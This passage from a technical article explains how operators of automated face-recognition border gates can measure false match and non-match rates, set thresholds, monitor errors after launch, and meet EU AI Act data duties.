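This can mislead badly. Suppose one traveller in 5,000 has a face that falsely matches 1% of strangers, and nobody else ever matches anyone. A random pair includes such a person about four times in 10,000, so the FMR is 0.0004 × 0.01, or 4 in a million, which is four times the limit. Yet a group of 2,500 volunteers has a 61% chance of containing none of these people, in which case the test finds no false matches. If the group's 3.1 million comparisons were independent, the chance of finding none would be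 about 4 in a million.

The standard error of an FMR measured on all pairs of n people is approximately

√( 4V / n + 2 × FMR / n² )

where V is the variance between people in how often each one falsely matches strangers. The second term is the error one would get from independent comparisons. In the example, V is about 0.00000002 and the first term dominates, making the standard error five times as large as a calculation for independent pairs would suggest. Adding pictures of the same volunteers hardly helps, because V / n shrinks only as the number of people grows. To get 3 million fully independent comparisons, the operator would need 6 million people and would use each of them once.

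Most of the pairs are also unlike real impostor attempts, because an impostor is likely to use the passport of someone of the same sex, age and origin. If the 2,500 volunteers fall equally into 50 groups defined by these traits, only about 61,000 pairs, or 2% of the total, are within a group. Finding no false matches among them would show, at best, that the FMR for similar strangers is below about 1 in 20,000.

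Government testers can run many more comparisons. Grother and colleagues searched a gallery of 12 million people for 331,201 people who were not in it, making almost 4 trillion comparisons. At a threshold that returned a stranger in 1 search in 400, they calculated a false match rate of about 1 in 5 billion. But the photos were mugshots, so this estimate is not as precise for photos taken at a gate.

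False non-matches are much easier to measure because they are common. If 1,000 volunteers walk through with their own passports, an operator should expect about two rejections at a rate of 1 in 500 and about 33 at a rate of 1 in 30. A modest trial would therefore reveal a problem as large as the kiosk gap, but it would provide little evidence about impostors.

### People the network has already seen

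An operator could test the software on a public collection of faces instead of recruiting anyone, but developers train on photographs from the same websites. Wu and colleagues used software and human annotators to compare LFW, the test set of news photographs, with MS1MV2, a popular training collection. They found 2,009 of the people in LFW, or 47%, in MS1MV2, along with 384 duplicate or nearly duplicate images.

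The average measured gain in accuracy from such overlap was modest and depended on the pictures. It was zero on ordinary LFW photographs, where accuracy was already near 99.8%. It was 0.6 percentage points when the faces had masks drawn on them, and 1.0 point when the pictures contained noise designed to fool a network. The gain on the noisy pictures ranged from 0.3 to 2.0 points, depending on the training method.

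Gains of this size matter when two products differ by only a few tenths of a point, and the effect can be much larger at the strict thresholds that Dai and colleagues studied. NIST avoids the problem by keeping its images from developers. An operator can avoid it in its own trial by not testing on people whose pictures it has already given the vendor for tuning.

### A bound with an unknown term

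If the operator knows the error rate on old data and has some unlabelled data from the new site, learning theory offers a limit on the new error rate. Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved the standard version for rules that sort inputs into two classes:

error on new data ≤ error on old data + D + λ

Any two rules that the system could use disagree on some share of the old data and some share of the new data. D is the largest difference between those two shares over all pairs of rules. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of old-data error and new-data error that any single rule can achieve.

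When a gate's network is fixed, its possible decision rules differ only in their threshold. Two thresholds disagree about the comparisons that score between them, so D is the largest change, from the test to the gate, in the share of scores falling within any one interval. An operator can estimate D without knowing who anyone is. For example, if 4% of comparisons score between 0.3 and 0.5 in the test and 12% do at the gate, and no other interval changes by more, D is 8 percentage points. If the test error was 0.2%, the error at the gate is then at most 8.2% plus λ.

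This guarantee is weak, and the actual error may be far below 8%. The guarantee is even weaker for false matches. One can apply the bound to non-mated comparisons alone, but D would then have to be smaller than 1 in a million for the bound to be useful, and showing that takes about as many comparisons as measuring the FMR directly.

The operator cannot calculate λ without labels from the new site. λ is small if some threshold works well in both places, and large if, say, the new camera cuts off so many faces that no threshold does. If the scores of people who use morphs have the same distribution as those of honest travellers, D is zero however many morph users pass, and the whole increase in error is in λ. A change in the unlabelled scores is therefore a reason to investigate, but the system can become less safe without one.

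Developers can also assume a limit on the shift and prepare for the worst case within it. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *A data variation robust learning model based on importance sampling*, do this for face verification. If q is the training distribution, they choose the network that minimises

the largest average loss over every distribution p with KL(p ‖ q) ≤ C

where KL is a standard measure of how much p differs from q, and C is the largest difference the developer wants to allow. In practice, the method gives more weight to training examples that the network gets wrong. A network trained on Caucasian faces improved from 82.2% to 83.2% accuracy on African faces and from 93.6% to 94.2% on Caucasian ones. The gap between the groups hardly changed. The method can only give new weights to pictures the developer already has, and nobody at a new gate can say what C should be.

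### Running the gate with officers beside it

The most informative option is a labelled trial at the site. For the first few weeks, the gate can record its decisions while officers check every passport as before. When an officer accepts a traveller whom the software would have rejected, the operator records a false non-match. The trial covers the site's own lighting and its actual travellers, including the tall people, tired children and wearers of glasses whom a test with volunteers might miss.

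The same pictures also supply non-mated comparisons from the relevant population. If 10,000 travellers pass in a day, comparing each live picture with the other 9,999 passport pictures gives about 100 million comparisons. At an FMR of 1 in a million, about 100 of them would be false matches. The day's travellers would include about two of the easily matched people in the earlier example, and further days would bring new ones.

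Such a trial needs full staffing, even though the gate is meant to save staff. Its labels aren't perfect either, since officers sometimes accept impostors, and the operator would then count a correct rejection as an error. Grother and colleagues list twins and people enrolled under two identities among the causes of very high scores between different enrolled identities. Families often travel on the same day, so a comparison of one day's passengers would include more siblings than a random sample.

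Law may also limit what the operator can keep. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the United States deletes, after 12 hours, the face pictures of citizens who opt in at the border, but keeps those of non-citizens for 75 years. An operator under such rules would have to compare citizens' pictures before they are deleted, or it would calibrate the threshold only on non-citizens and use it for everybody. An operator allowed to keep a picture may still not be allowed to test software with it.

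### Estimating errors without knowing who anyone is

Sometimes an organisation has many pictures and no names. Chouldechova, Deng and colleagues, in *Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Bias Benchmarking in Face Recognition*, developed a method called SPE-FR for this situation. It treats the scores of all pairs as a mixture of two overlapping curves:

p(s) = π · p₁(s) + (1 − π) · p₀(s)

Here p₁ is the distribution of mated scores, p₀ is the distribution of non-mated scores, and π is the unknown share of mated pairs. The method assumes a general shape for both curves, with separate widths to the left and right of the peak and adjustable tails. It then estimates the values of π and the other parameters that best fit the scores, and calculates the FMR and FNMR from the fitted curves. The vendor or tester needs only the scores and, to compare groups, a group label for each picture.

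Chouldechova and colleagues compared the estimates with the true error rates on two public collections. On RFW, the true values generally fell within the method's uncertainty bands, though the bands were wide. On the MORPH mugshots, the true values fell outside the bands. The estimated FNMR was too high and the estimated FMR too low, which would encourage an operator to set the threshold too low. The method still identified which groups had more errors. It also came closer to the true FNMR on MORPH than an older method that used 256 labelled pairs.

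The strictest overall FMR tested was 1 in 1,000. Setting the threshold for a border gate requires an estimate much further out in the tail, where there are few scores and the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. On a normal curve, about 1 score in a million is more than 4.75 standard deviations above the mean. On a Student's t curve with ten degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, about 390 in a million exceed the same value. The two curves look much alike in the middle, where most of the data lie.

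SPE-FR therefore suits an early check, for example on a batch of anonymous kiosk pictures from another airport. Once the gate is running, every live picture comes with a passport, so the operator has better labels than the method can infer.

### A threshold for each group

Since FMRs differ between groups, the operator could give each group its own threshold. NIST points out that most systems cannot do this, but a gate can read the holder's age, sex and nationality from the passport. Nationality, however, is a poor guide to ethnicity.

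A stricter threshold for one group can send more of its honest members to the manual desk. In the normal model used earlier, a group whose non-mated scores are higher by 0.8 standard deviations needs a threshold of 5.07 instead of 4.27 to have the same FMR as the others. If mated scores average 7 with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, the stricter threshold raises the second group's FNMR from 0.3% to 2.7%. If the group's mated scores are also higher by 0.8, its FNMR at the stricter threshold is 0.3%, the same as everyone else's. The operator therefore has to measure both mated and non-mated scores before deciding.

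Each group also needs its own calibration data. At 2,500 people per group, 50 groups would require 125,000 people, and even then the pairs would not be independent. Small groups would have the least reliable thresholds. Score normalisation would avoid the need for group labels, but it requires a cohort that resembles the new travellers, which a new gate does not have.

### After opening day

Monitoring can catch a rise in false non-matches because rejected travellers go to an officer, who establishes their identity. With 10,000 travellers a day and a normal rejection rate of 3%, the standard error of the daily rate is 0.17 percentage points, so a rise to 3.6% would stand out within a day. The cause may be a dirty lens, low winter sun or a school holiday that brings more children, so the operator should compare rates by camera, hour and age group before changing the threshold.

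False matches leave no such trace. The operator can detect a rising FMR among ordinary strangers by repeating the cross-comparisons of live pictures with other people's passports. To find impostors who choose a lookalike's passport or use a morph, it has to manually check a random sample of the travellers the gate accepted. If one traveller in 100,000 is an impostor, an operator checking 1% of those accepted at the 10,000-a-day gate would take about 1,000 days on average to check the first one.

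Recalibration can mislead the operator if it uses the gate's decisions as labels. Accepted travellers all scored above the threshold, so a sample of them has an FNMR of zero at any threshold up to the current one. The sample also includes every successful impostor as a mated pair. The operator therefore needs data on rejected travellers and the officers' findings as well, and should run a final test on people whose data it did not use to choose the new threshold. It needs to repeat this work after a software update.

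### The European duty to use representative data

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes part of this a legal duty. Providers of high-risk systems must use training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also reflect the geographical, behavioural and functional setting where the system will be used. An operator that controls the input data must ensure that they, too, are relevant and representative.

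An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including some in border control. The Act as adopted in 2024 had already given existing components of the EU's large border databases, such as the Entry/Exit System, until the end of 2030 to comply.

Many gates may fall outside the duty, because the Act's list excludes the verification of travel documents and systems whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. The duty probably doesn't cover a gate that compares a traveller with his own passport, but it probably does cover software that searches a gallery to identify him. Even where the duty applies, the Act sets no minimum number of people and no FMR, so providers and regulators will have to decide whether a collection of good visa portraits is "sufficiently representative" of people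 looking down at a touchscreen.
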